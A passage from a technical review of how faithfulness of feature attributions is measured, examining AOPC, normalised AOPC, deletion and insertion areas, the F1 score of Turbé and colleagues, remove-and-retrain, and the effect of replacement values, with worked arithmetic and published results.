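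For methods that give every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model reads). They also call these averages AOPC. Three of the five levels lie in the top tenth of the ranking and all five have equal weight, so the average emphasizes the most important words, almost the opposite of a score with a long flat extension. The levels also suit short texts poorly. Inputs in one dataset, e-SNLI, average 16 tokens, and 1% of that is less than one token.

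Their results show why comprehensiveness and sufficiency should be read together. On e-SNLI, ranking words by attention, the weights with which the network combines information from different positions, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.105, slightly better than the 0.081 for random rankings. But its sufficiency was 0.583, clearly worse than the 0.487 for random rankings. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, beat random rankings on both scores, with a comprehensiveness of 0.437 and a sufficiency of 0.389.

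Neither score covers every sense of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists them among several measures that are not equivalent. Another of these measures checks whether the relevances add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference input. Methods with this property built in pass automatically, even if they rank the words poorly.

### Why raw areas do not compare across models

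It is tempting to use these scores to decide which of two models is easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies in leading venues that compare AOPC across models, and they argue that such comparisons are invalid. Their simplest counterexample has two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

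Both models output 1, and the correct attribution for each is its list of coefficients. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ in the correct order produces drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, for a comprehensiveness of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, and the comprehensiveness is 0.90. Both attributions are correct, but $f_2$ scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs.

Interactions between inputs make AOPC even harder to compare across models. Edin and colleagues describe a model that adds 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present and 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is present. The best order of removal has an AOPC of 0.6, because the first removal never changes the model's output. If each "or" becomes "and", every order has an AOPC between 0.65 and 0.925, so even the worst order for the second model scores higher than the best order for the first.

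Subtracting the result of a random order, as Early and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. Random orders average 0.625 for both linear models, so the two perfect attributions would still get different scores, 0.125 and 0.275. Dividing by the original probability changes nothing, because that probability is 1 in all these examples. $AUC\,\tilde{S}_{\text{top}}$ therefore has the same problem.

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can reach for that model and input:

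$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both perfect attributions now have a comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the limits takes the most computation. A text of 12 words has about 479 million possible orders, so trying them all is practical only for very short texts. For longer texts, beam search builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the best $B$ partial orders at each stage. For a text of $N$ words, this takes about $BN^2$ model runs for each limit.

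They tested the idea on five text datasets, with twelve language models of four types (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and eight attribution methods. On 339 Yelp reviews short enough for them to try every order, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

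They then ranked models and methods on longer texts, with and without the normalisation. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
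| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly reorders the models and leaves the order of the attribution methods largely unchanged, though SNLI sufficiency is an exception. For one model and one input, the order of the methods can't change, because normalisation rescales every method's score in the same way. It can change after averaging over inputs, and the correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 suggest that it sometimes does. Turbé and colleagues mainly use their area to rank methods on a fixed network and dataset, which looks fairly safe from this objection, but comparing their areas between a convolutional network and a Transformer is not safe from it.

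Differences between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions that the attribution methods share, such as feature independence, but they did not test this.

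A normalised score of 1 means that no order does better on the removal test, but the attribution may still be unfaithful if the test is flawed. Beam search can also miss the true limits. A beam of 5 was enough for most datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000, perhaps because several words must be removed together before the prediction changes. Even with a beam of 5, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a data-centre GPU.

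Normalisation had less effect on long texts, and Edin and colleagues offer a plausible reason. If a model uses only a few words of a long review, most removals don't change its score. Averaging over these steps pushes comprehensiveness towards the full drop and sufficiency towards zero for any reasonable ranking. The ten ignored time steps in the example of methods A and B similarly raised both scores without changing the rankings. A high area on a long input may therefore mostly reflect the input's length.

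### How recent papers use these areas

Deletion and insertion are still common for images, but the details vary. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) black out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in steps of 10%. They defend the area as a "robust summary" that captures both early and cumulative effects. The area does include both, but it lets one compensate for the other, and a first step of 10% is coarse. They also apply the area to a new question, why the model chose one class over another, by plotting the difference between the two class probabilities as pixels are removed.

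Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, use much smaller steps, replacing 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred version, on 500 images of birds and dogs. Deletion scores from these two papers can't be compared. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, report both areas alongside measures of how well a map matches annotated objects. They treat the areas as imperfect because the model never saw such altered images in training.

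In work on language models, whether a higher score is better now varies between papers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces the fall in probability with a count of changed predictions, averaged over every possible number of words. Its sufficiency score counts the predictions that stay the same when only the top-ranked words remain, so higher is better, the reverse of the original definition. Edin and colleagues suspect that counts of changed predictions also favour models that rely on few words.

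*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts sufficiency and comprehensiveness to generated text and reverses both, so that a good attribution has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. This is apparently because both scores measure how far the newly generated text still supports the original sentence. Removing the right source sentence may not change the output much, since the model may have learned the fact in training, so a correct attribution can still score poorly.

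*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers affects a language model's explanations. A model with fewer layers is a different model, so this is the kind of comparison Edin and colleagues warn about. A change in the raw scores could mean the explanations became less faithful, or that the smaller model relies on more words or combines them differently.

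Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a related flaw in a "soft" version of the two scores. This version keeps or removes each word at random, with a probability equal to the word's relevance, so a method that gives every word high relevance keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random relevance kept about 80 words on average, while most of the real methods kept about 20. Random relevance also ranked second of the eight methods on soft sufficiency. Huang and Chan therefore rescale the relevances until every method keeps the same expected share of words, repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%, and take the area under the curve.

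The paper's own attribution method has the best average area for soft comprehensiveness on both language models tested, but on one of them the lead comes from a single dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Soft comprehensiveness is a ratio that can exceed 1, and the areas range from about 1.6 to 2.4 on BoolQ but stay below 0.9 on the other four datasets. Averaged over those four, the method scores 0.55, behind three others, including plain attention at 0.57.

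The area also does not show where on the curve the methods do well. Huang and Chan report that the attribution methods beat random relevance only when the expected share of words is above one half. They can't tell whether this is because the models need that much context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

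## The F1 score that combines the most and least important inputs

A large top-first area is weak evidence that the bottom of a ranking is right. The model's score for the class has usually lost most of its value before the tester reaches the least relevant points, so their order hardly affects the curve. In the ten-step example, the drop is 0.70 after three points and 0.80 after all five. Swapping the last two points changes only the fourth value. If that value stays between 0.70 and 0.80, the area of 0.685 changes by at most 0.005.

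The low end of the ranking matters to anyone who wants to use attributions to discard inputs. Serramazza and colleagues, for example, use them to choose which channels of a time series a classifier can do without. Bottom-first corruption tests the low end directly because it corrupts the supposedly unimportant points while the rest of the input is intact.

Researchers have long plotted both orders but have often scored only one. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) flipped pixels in both orders and at random, but compared versions of its method by a single area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) defines both orders but uses only top-first order in its analysis. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues also ranked methods by one area in *InterpretTime* (2022), the first version of their study,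 and added the F1 score later.

### The formula

Write $A$ for the top-first area and $B$ for the bottom-first area. A good ranking has a large $A$ and a small $B$, and Turbé and colleagues combine the two as

$$F1\,\tilde{S} = \frac{A(1-B)}{A + (1-B)}.$$

They describe this as a harmonic mean of $A$ and $1-B$, but the formula omits the factor of 2 in a harmonic mean's numerator, so a perfect result of $A = 1$ and $B = 0$ scores 0.5 instead of 1. The omission doesn't affect any ranking, but a reader who expects a maximum of 1 will underrate a score of 0.3.

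The result also depends on whether the tester extends the curves to the right edge, as the ten-step example shows. The last column shows the score for the same five points ranked in reverse.

| Curves extended | $A$ | $B$ | F1 | F1, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.285 | 0.085 | 0.217 | 0.076 |
| Top-first only | 0.685 | 0.085 | 0.392 | 0.289 |
| Both | 0.685 | 0.485 | 0.294 | 0.191 |

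The article mentions the extension only for the top-first area, so the middle row follows its wording literally. The penalty for a bad ranking is also smallest in that row, where a completely reversed ranking keeps 74% of the score.

F1 has no fixed value for a useless ranking either. If the order is random, top-first and bottom-first corruption are equivalent, so $A = B$ and the score is $A(1-A)$. This can be any value up to 0.25, depending on how sensitive the model is to noise.

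### The benchmark

Turbé and colleagues applied both scores to six attribution methods, three kinds of network and three datasets. Each sample in the synthetic dataset has six signals, all slow sine waves. Two of them, chosen at random for each sample, also carry a faster wave for 100 time steps, and the class depends on whether the two fast frequencies add up to at least 60. Each of the other four has an even chance of containing a square wave that doesn't affect the class. Each sample in the FordA dataset is a single 500-step signal from a car subsystem, and the task is to detect an anomaly. The third dataset is the electrocardiograms, reduced to one average heartbeat per lead.

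The networks were a convolutional network (CNN), a Transformer and a Bi-LSTM, which reads the series step by step in both directions. Their test accuracy was between 93% and 96% on the synthetic data and the electrocardiograms. On FordA it was 94% for the CNN, 85% for the Transformer and 77% for the Bi-LSTM.

Each cell below gives the top-first area, then F1. ECG stands for the electrocardiograms.

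| Network | Method | Synthetic | FordA | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | DeepLift | 0.381 / 0.165 | 0.248 / 0.105 | 0.165 / 0.068 |
| | DeepLiftShap | 0.439 / 0.182 | 0.296 / 0.108 | 0.156 / 0.061 |
| | GradShap | 0.392 / 0.172 | 0.283 / 0.126 | 0.262 / 0.110 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.480 / 0.196 | 0.364 / 0.130 | 0.326 / 0.131 |
| | KernelShap | 0.291 / 0.131 | 0.207 / 0.084 | 0.099 / 0.028 |
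| | Shapley Value Sampling | 0.554 / 0.210 | 0.380 / 0.173 | 0.348 / 0.139 |
| | Random | 0.302 / – | 0.181 / – | 0.088 / – |
| CNN | DeepLift | 0.626 / 0.245 | 0.483 / 0.206 | 0.280 / 0.122 |
| | DeepLiftShap | 0.717 / 0.284 | 0.487 / 0.259 | 0.465 / 0.200 |
| | GradShap | 0.673 / 0.252 | 0.419 / 0.171 | 0.357 / 0.156 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.659 / 0.246 | 0.485 / 0.178 | 0.313 / 0.134 |
| | KernelShap | 0.335 / 0.155 | 0.247 / 0.102 | 0.025 / −0.006 |
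| | Shapley Value Sampling | 0.757 / 0.276 | 0.499 / 0.194 | 0.341 / 0.142 |
| | Random | 0.312 / – | 0.214 / – | 0.047 / – |
| Transformer | DeepLift | 0.652 / 0.243 | 0.309 / 0.096 | 0.441 / 0.168 |
| | DeepLiftShap | 0.800 / 0.277 | 0.330 / 0.107 | 0.539 / 0.217 |
| | GradShap | 0.943 / 0.301 | 0.382 / 0.141 | 0.584 / 0.222 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.929 / 0.301 | 0.438 / 0.170 | 0.581 / 0.215 |
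| | KernelShap | 0.362 / 0.156 | 0.272 / 0.108 | 0.150 / 0.051 |
| | Shapley Value Sampling | 0.943 / 0.303 | 0.650 / 0.245 | 0.619 / 0.228 |
| | Random | 0.407 / – | 0.248 / – | 0.156 / – |

Shapley Value Sampling has the largest area, or ties for it, in eight of the nine combinations. The exception is the CNN on electrocardiograms, where DeepLiftShap leads clearly. On every dataset, Shapley Value Sampling has the highest F1 for the Bi-LSTM and the Transformer, and DeepLiftShap has the highest for the CNN. The table has no error margins, so a lead of 0.303 over 0.301 is weak evidence of a real difference. It also lacks an F1 for random relevance, which would help because F1 has no fixed value for a useless ranking.

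Shapley Value Sampling, the leading method, is also the slowest. When Serramazza and colleagues ran the methods on a similar synthetic dataset with a Transformer called ConvTran, it took 6.3 hours, while Integrated Gradients took 15.5 seconds.

They could not reproduce the original results. When they replaced points with random noise, as Turbé and colleagues had done, the areas were almost the same for every method. However, they used different networks, added two uninformative signals and left out the noise that the original team had added during training, so this was not a strict replication. With means and zeros as replacement values, the areas differed more between methods. Feature Ablation, which removes one point at a time and records the change in the output, ranked first for all four networks, and Shapley Value Sampling ranked between third and sixth. Shapley Value Sampling ranked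 first for three of the four networks when they computed one relevance value per chunk of the series. Its lead in the original table may therefore depend a good deal on the setup.

### Which curves the published F1 scores use

One F1 score in the original table is inconsistent with the formula and the area printed beside it. For KernelShap with the CNN on electrocardiograms, the area is 0.025 and F1 is −0.006. With $A = 0.025$, the formula gives −0.006 only if $B$ is about 1.005, which is impossible because no drop, and therefore no area, can exceed 1.

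The entry makes sense if F1 uses the measured curves without the extension. $A$ would then be about −0.006, meaning that corrupting KernelShap's top points made the network very slightly more confident on average. The curve presumably ended above zero, and extending it at that height would have raised the area to the printed 0.025.

Other entries suggest the same. If the printed areas were used to compute F1, $B$ would have to be larger than $A$ in 42 of the 54 cases, so most of the rankings would work better reversed. For Shapley Value Sampling with the Bi-LSTM on electrocardiograms, $A$ would be 0.35 and $B$ 0.77, which is hard to believe for the best method in that group. Wei and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, define F1 on curves averaged over all inputs and mention no extension.

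This is an inference from the arithmetic. Computing F1 for each input and then averaging could also give a lower result than the printed areas imply. Results from Serramazza and colleagues are consistent with that possibility. They drew their random relevances from between 0 and 1, so every point is positive and the curves already reach the right edge. For one network, a ResNet, random relevance had an area of 0.321, so F1 should be 0.321 × 0.679 = 0.218, but they report 0.121. Averaging over inputs could produce that gap, and so could code that treated only some of the random values as positive.

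### A ceiling that rises with the number of marked points

If F1 does use unextended curves, it favours methods that spread positive relevance widely. Suppose a method gives positive relevance to a fraction $p$ of the input. The measured curve then has width $p$, and because no drop exceeds 1, $A$ is at most $p$. If $B$ is not negative, $1-B$ is at most 1. F1 rises with both quantities, so

$$F1\,\tilde{S} \;\leq\; \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

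The highest F1 score a method can get is 0.17 if it marks a fifth of the input, 0.33 if it marks half and 0.5 if it marks everything.

In the synthetic data, the two fast waves cover 200 of 3,000 points. If a network used exactly those points and an attribution marked exactly those points, the attribution's F1 could not exceed 0.0625. KernelShap scored 0.156 with the Transformer, even though its area was no better than that of a random order. The ideal attribution would do much better on the top-first area, with its extension. A method can reach the highest F1 in the table, 0.303, only by marking at least 43% of the input.

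With ConvTran, Serramazza and colleagues found that Saliency and Feature Ablation tied for the highest F1, at 0.256. Yet Saliency's area was only 0.439, against 0.433 for random relevance and 0.619 for Feature Ablation. Saliency uses the size of the gradient, which is never negative, so it gives nearly every point positive relevance. Its curves therefore need no extension, and we can solve the F1 formula for its bottom-first area, which is about 0.39. Corrupting its most relevant points first thus lowered the model's score only slightly more than corrupting its least relevant points first.

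F1 can also capture something that the area does not. On a ResNet variant, the method dCAM had an area of 0.393, again hardly above the 0.391 for random relevance, but the highest F1, 0.273. dCAM also matched the planted signal far better than any other method tested on that network, with a ROC AUC of 0.914 against the planted points, where 0.5 is chance. The next best was 0.637. Here the high F1 may well reflect a real ability to identify points that do not matter.

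Without the extension, though, F1 depends only weakly on the bottom-first area. If $B$ doubles in the ten-step example, from 0.085 to 0.170, F1 falls only from 0.217 to 0.212. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smaller term, which here is $A$, because $A$ can't exceed $p$ while $1-B$ is usually close to 1. At these values, a small change in $A$ changes F1 about ten times as much as an equal change in $B$. This probably explains why Serramazza and colleagues found F1 mostly proportional to the area and then focused on the area alone.

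### When the two scores disagree

Turbé and colleagues note that the area and F1 scores rank the methods consistently for the Bi-LSTM and the Transformer, while F1 favours DeepLiftShap for the CNN. For the Bi-LSTM and the Transformer, the two scores agree on the top method but sometimes differ on the lower places. With the Transformer on FordA, for example, KernelShap is last by area and fourth by F1.

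The clearest conflict over first place is for the CNN on synthetic data, where Shapley Value Sampling has the larger area (0.757 against 0.717) but DeepLiftShap has the higher F1 (0.284 against 0.276). This conflict seems stable. Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on a four-signal version of the data, with and without added noise, and rescaled each score so that the worst of the six methods got 0 and the best got 1. For the CNN, Shapley Value Sampling averaged 0.99 by area and 0.74 by F1, while DeepLiftShap averaged 0.95 and 1.00.

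DeepLiftShap may be better at identifying unimportant points, but if F1 uses unextended curves, its lead on FordA is probably due at least partly to marking more points as positive. The extension is larger when a method marks fewer points. DeepLiftShap's F1 of 0.259 on FordA requires a measured top-first area of at least 0.35, so the extension contributed at most 0.14 to its printed area of 0.487. For Shapley Value Sampling, an F1 of 0.194 fits a measured area of about 0.25 if $B$ is small, and the extension would then have contributed another 0.25.

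### Scores based on the gap between the orders

A simpler way to combine the two orders is to subtract one from the other. The degradation score is the average gap between the bottom-first and top-first probability curves:

$$DS = \int_0^1 \left[S_{\text{bottom}}(\phi) - S_{\text{top}}(\phi)\right] d\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the corrupted share of the input. For a single prediction it equals $S(X)(A - B)$. In the ten-step example that is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, whether or not the tester extends the curves, because both end at the same height and the extensions cancel. A random order scores 0 on average and the reversed ranking scores −0.18, so the sign has a clear meaning. The score also takes the low end more seriously than F1 does. Doubling $B$ to 0.170 cuts it from 0.18 to about 0.10.

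Šimić and colleagues (2022) proposed a weighted version, in which the gap counts more at some levels of corruption than at others. Another version adjusts for differences between classes. Weighting requires choosing which part of the ranking matters most, a choice the plain average avoids.

For images, the symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues (2024) likewise subtracts the top-first area under the prediction curve from the bottom-first area. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) used it to compare explanations of three networks on ImageNet photographs. The test replaced pixels with the image's mean value at ten levels, from none of the image to all of it. The two orders were combined partly because either one alone can rank explanations differently when the replacement value changes.

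Subtraction does not remove the ceiling, because the curves differ only over a width of $p$ when the tester corrupts only positively relevant points. The ideal attribution in the synthetic data could then reach a gap of at most 0.067. Ranking every point, as the image tests do, with points of zero or negative relevance at the bottom, fixes this. If corrupting the 200 planted points takes the probability from 1 to 0 and the other points have no effect, the ideal attribution then gets a gap of at least 0.87 and an F1 of at least 0.47.

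The gap also doesn't show how large the two areas are. Areas of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same difference as areas of 0.9 and 0.7, but in the second case corrupting even the supposedly unimportant points removes most of the model's confidence. F1 distinguishes these two cases, with 0.300 for the first and 0.225 for the second, but it is also 0.225 for areas of 0.3 and 0.1. Reporting $A$ and $B$ separately would avoid the problem and take one more column.

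## Whether the drop shows lost information or an unfamiliar input

The area, F1 and gap scores all depend on the drop in the model's score, which can have causes largely unrelated to the ranking. A heartbeat with a third of its points replaced by noise is unlike the inputs the classifier was trained on, a mismatch known as distribution shift. A large drop may mean that the model relied on the corrupted points, or only that it performs poorly on damaged inputs.

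It helps to split the drop into two parts. Let $q$ be the probability that an ideal classifier would give the predicted class if it knew which points were corrupted and ignored them. Then

$$S(X) - S(\bar{X}) = \underbrace{[S(X) - q]}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{[q - S(\bar{X})]}_{\text{unfamiliar input}}.$$

Suppose the original probability is 0.90, $q$ is 0.70 and the model's probability after corruption is 0.30. Lost information then accounts for 0.20 of the drop and unfamiliarity for 0.40, but the tester sees only the total of 0.60.

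Comparing the attribution's order with a random order removes some of the problem. Both orders corrupt the same number of points, so a general sensitivity to noise lowers the score in both. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, use a strict version of this control for heatmaps that explain a detector of AI-generated photographs. They accept a map only if deleting the region it highlights lowers the detector's score more than deleting regions chosen without using the detector, such as the centre of the image. Of seventeen maps, twelve beat a random map on locally edited photographs and eight did on fully generated ones. They concede that an image with a region deleted falls outside the data distribution, and they limit their claim to the replacement strategy they used. Such controls don't remove the problem entirely, because compact and scattered corruption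 can disturb a model to different degrees.

### Retraining on corrupted data

Hooker and colleagues proposed another solution, remove and retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester computes attributions for all training and test images and replaces the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of each image, with a constant value. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on such images, unfamiliarity is no longer a good explanation for low accuracy.

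An experiment on artificial data shows the benefit of retraining. It uses a deliberately wrong ranking, which removes the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy falls early, as it would if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stays level until 75% of the inputs have been removed and removal reaches the informative features.

ROAR requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues train five for every attribution method and level of corruption, to average out the differences between runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used three runs, eight methods and five levels, which makes 120 networks. That was too many for ImageNet, so the test used the small images of CIFAR-10. The benchmark of Turbé and colleagues has six methods, eleven levels and two orders. With five runs each, ROAR would need 660 networks for every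 combination of architecture and dataset.

The more serious objection is that ROAR tests a different model. Turbé and colleagues argue that we can expect two networks to be similar only if their training data come from the same distribution, and ROAR deliberately changes that distribution. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise treats ROAR more as an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features than as a test of a particular model.

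Suppose two inputs carry the same information and a network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first input highest, so ROAR removes it. The retrained network learns to use the second input instead, so its accuracy doesn't change and the correct attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues note that with completely redundant inputs, accuracy might not fall until all of them are gone. ROAR estimates something like $q$ in the equation above, which depends on what the data still contain, not on what the original model used.

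Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so much of their information is redundant. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, and for three methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Those methods may have ranked the wrong pixels highest, or the remaining pixels may have supplied the same information. The same experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the method the paper introduces, and smoothing that method's maps brought it level with them. Smoothing a map adds no information about the model, but it causes neighbouring pixels to be removed together. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias of this kind towards blurry maps.

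### Training with noise from the start

Turbé and colleagues wanted to avoid both retraining and distribution shift. They trained their networks from the start on partly corrupted series, so that the corrupted test inputs would look familiar. For each batch of training data, they drew a fraction $\gamma$ of the series to corrupt and a block length $\beta$:

$$\gamma \sim \mathcal{U}(0,\, 0.8), \qquad \beta \sim \mathcal{U}(1,\, 7).$$

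Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution. They then replaced randomly placed blocks of $\beta$ consecutive time steps with draws from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the same noise the test uses. They based both ranges on real attributions. The limit of 0.8 covers the share of points that usually had positive relevance, and the block lengths match the runs of consecutive steps whose relevance was above the median of the positive values.

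From this they conclude that the change in score "can therefore not be attributed to a shift in the distribution". That conclusion is too strong, because the training noise falls at random, while the test noise goes where the relevance is high. The training probably does help, though. The electrocardiogram networks, for example, had low areas for random-order corruption, so they tolerate scattered noise well.

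If an attribution for the synthetic data ranks exactly the 200 points of the two informative waves highest, the test at some stage replaces both waves with noise and leaves the other 93% of the series intact. Training would produce the same input only if about 29 blocks of seven steps landed side by side on the two waves and nowhere else, which practically never happens. In this example, a better attribution therefore produces corrupted inputs that resemble the training data less, even though the type and amount of noise are the same.

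Block lengths cause a similar problem at higher levels of corruption. The range of block lengths, 1 to 7, fits the most relevant half of the positive points. Six of the eleven test levels corrupt more than half of the positive points, and short runs then merge into longer ones. The amount of noise can also exceed the trained range. With Saliency, which marks nearly every point as positive, the last three levels corrupt about 85, 95 and 100% of the input.

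Corruption also made the Transformer confident in the other class on the synthetic data, not merely unsure, which is another reason for doubt. This may be partly a real effect of selective removal, because the test corrupts only points with positive relevance and leaves the points that counted against the prediction. But the noise itself might also act as evidence for the other class, for instance if the network responds to it as it would to a fast wave. The area doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and training on randomly placed noise doesn't rule out the second.

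The remedy also changes the model. The training inputs are 40% noise on average, and only one batch in sixteen has less than 5%. This encourages the network to rely on many points, since any of them may be missing. The test computes the original probability $S(X)$ from the intact series, which lies at the very edge of the training range.

The remedy doesn't help with a model that is already in use and was trained without such noise. Its owner could train a second model with noise and test attributions on that, but then Turbé and colleagues' own objection to ROAR would apply, because the two models learned from different distributions. Their approach still takes much less compute than ROAR, since it needs one training run instead of hundreds. It also tests all attribution methods on the same network, and a developer who plans ahead can put the noise-trained network into use.

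### Natural-looking replacements and limited removal

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, by Rong and colleagues, identifies another problem with retraining. The shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a method marks the strokes of a handwritten 7 and the tester paints them grey, the grey pixels still form a 7, and the retrained network can learn to classify the image from that shape. Its accuracy stays high, so the test gives a good attribution a poor score.

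Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It fills all the gaps at once by solving a system of linear equations. The edges of the filled region are hard to see, so less information leaks through its shape. The image also stays closer to a natural one, so Rong and colleagues can test the original network without retraining. They found that different versions of the test ranked the methods more consistently with ROAD, and that it saved up to 99% of the computation needed for retraining.

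Filling gaps from the surroundings creates a different problem, because it restores some of the removed information. An isolated missing pixel comes back almost unchanged, while the middle of a large hole does not. A scattered map can therefore do worse than a blurry one even if it ranks single pixels better. This may partly explain why *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well. Time series would have the same problem. The fastest informative waves in the synthetic data have ten points per cycle, so the neighbours of an isolated missing point give a good estimate of its value.

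Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, take an approach closer to that of Turbé and colleagues. They fine-tune the trained model (train it a little further) on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed. The removal does not depend on any attribution, so no attribution method can leak information into the model. They also limit how much they remove in the test. If the top-ranked set is larger than the amount removed in fine-tuning, they remove only a random sample of it.

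F-Fidelity was tested on versions of an explanation deliberately made worse by mixing in random parts, so that their correct order was known. It recovered this order better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. The limit on removal prevents corruption beyond the range covered in training, and random sampling breaks up some of the long blocks. But removals sampled from the top-ranked parts still cluster in places where random removals rarely do. The fine-tuned model also differs from the original, but presumably less than a network trained from scratch.

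### How the replacement value changes the ranking of methods

ROAD's averages and the noise of Turbé and colleagues are two of many possible replacement values. A linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ shows why the choice matters even without any distribution shift. Replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i).$$

Suppose a linear model has weights of 3 and 1 and receives inputs of 1 and 5. Replacing each input in turn with zero lowers the score by 3 and 5, so the second input ranks as more important. If the replacement values are instead −1 and 4, which might be the averages of the two inputs, the drops are 6 and 1, and the first input ranks as more important. Both rankings are correct, because one measures contributions relative to zero and the other relative to a typical example.

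Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the best pixel order for the deletion score on a linear model depends on how the tester changes the pixels. If the tester replaces them with zero, the best order follows $w_i x_i$, and methods such as Integrated Gradients produce it. If the tester instead adds noise between 0 and 1 to each chosen pixel, the best order depends only on the weights $w_i$. They name Saliency, which ranks inputs from largest weight to smallest, as optimal in this case.

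The last step seems to have the sign reversed. The noise raises each chosen input by 0.5 on average, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive. Starting with the most negative weights therefore gives the lowest deletion score, and Saliency's order gives the highest. The best order still changes with the replacement value, so the main point still holds.

They then tested a real network, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images. They used eleven replacement values:

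- zero, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the dataset
- the mean colour of the image itself
- uniform or normally distributed noise
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- two versions of the image with part of its frequency representation scrambled.

The ranking of the methods by deletion score depended strongly on the replacement value. Tomsett and colleagues had already found in 2019 that the choice between mean and random colours can matter. A researcher who wanted a particular method to rank first could probably find a standard replacement value that favours it.

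The ranking by insertion score was much more stable over 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues do not take this as a good sign. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, which is very unfamiliar to the network. They argue that a method scores well if the first few pixels it inserts make the image familiar to the network, whatever the starting image was. The ranking would then reflect how quickly each method does this, not how faithful it is. On a Vision Transformer, with nine replacement values and 6,000 explanations, the insertion ranking was less stable and the deletion ranking was as unreliable as before.

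They measured unfamiliarity as the distance between the network's internal activations for an altered image and those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion area came from strongly unfamiliar images, while 80% of the deletion area came from fairly familiar ones. These figures depend on whether the tester plots the probability or the score drop, which weakens the apparent case for deletion. In the earlier ten-step example, half of the area under the probability curve lies in the first 28% of the horizontal axis, compared with the first 57% for the score-drop curve. The two areas are equivalent for a single prediction, so the location of most of the area is a poor guide to how much unfamiliar inputs affect the result.

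Their other main finding is a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar, both of which a good replacement value should do. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell as the replacement values spread over the image. None of the standard values did both well, and those that removed more information also made the images more unfamiliar. Some did not remove everything. Given an image made up only of these values, the network still predicted certain classes with high confidence, so such values can favour one class over another.

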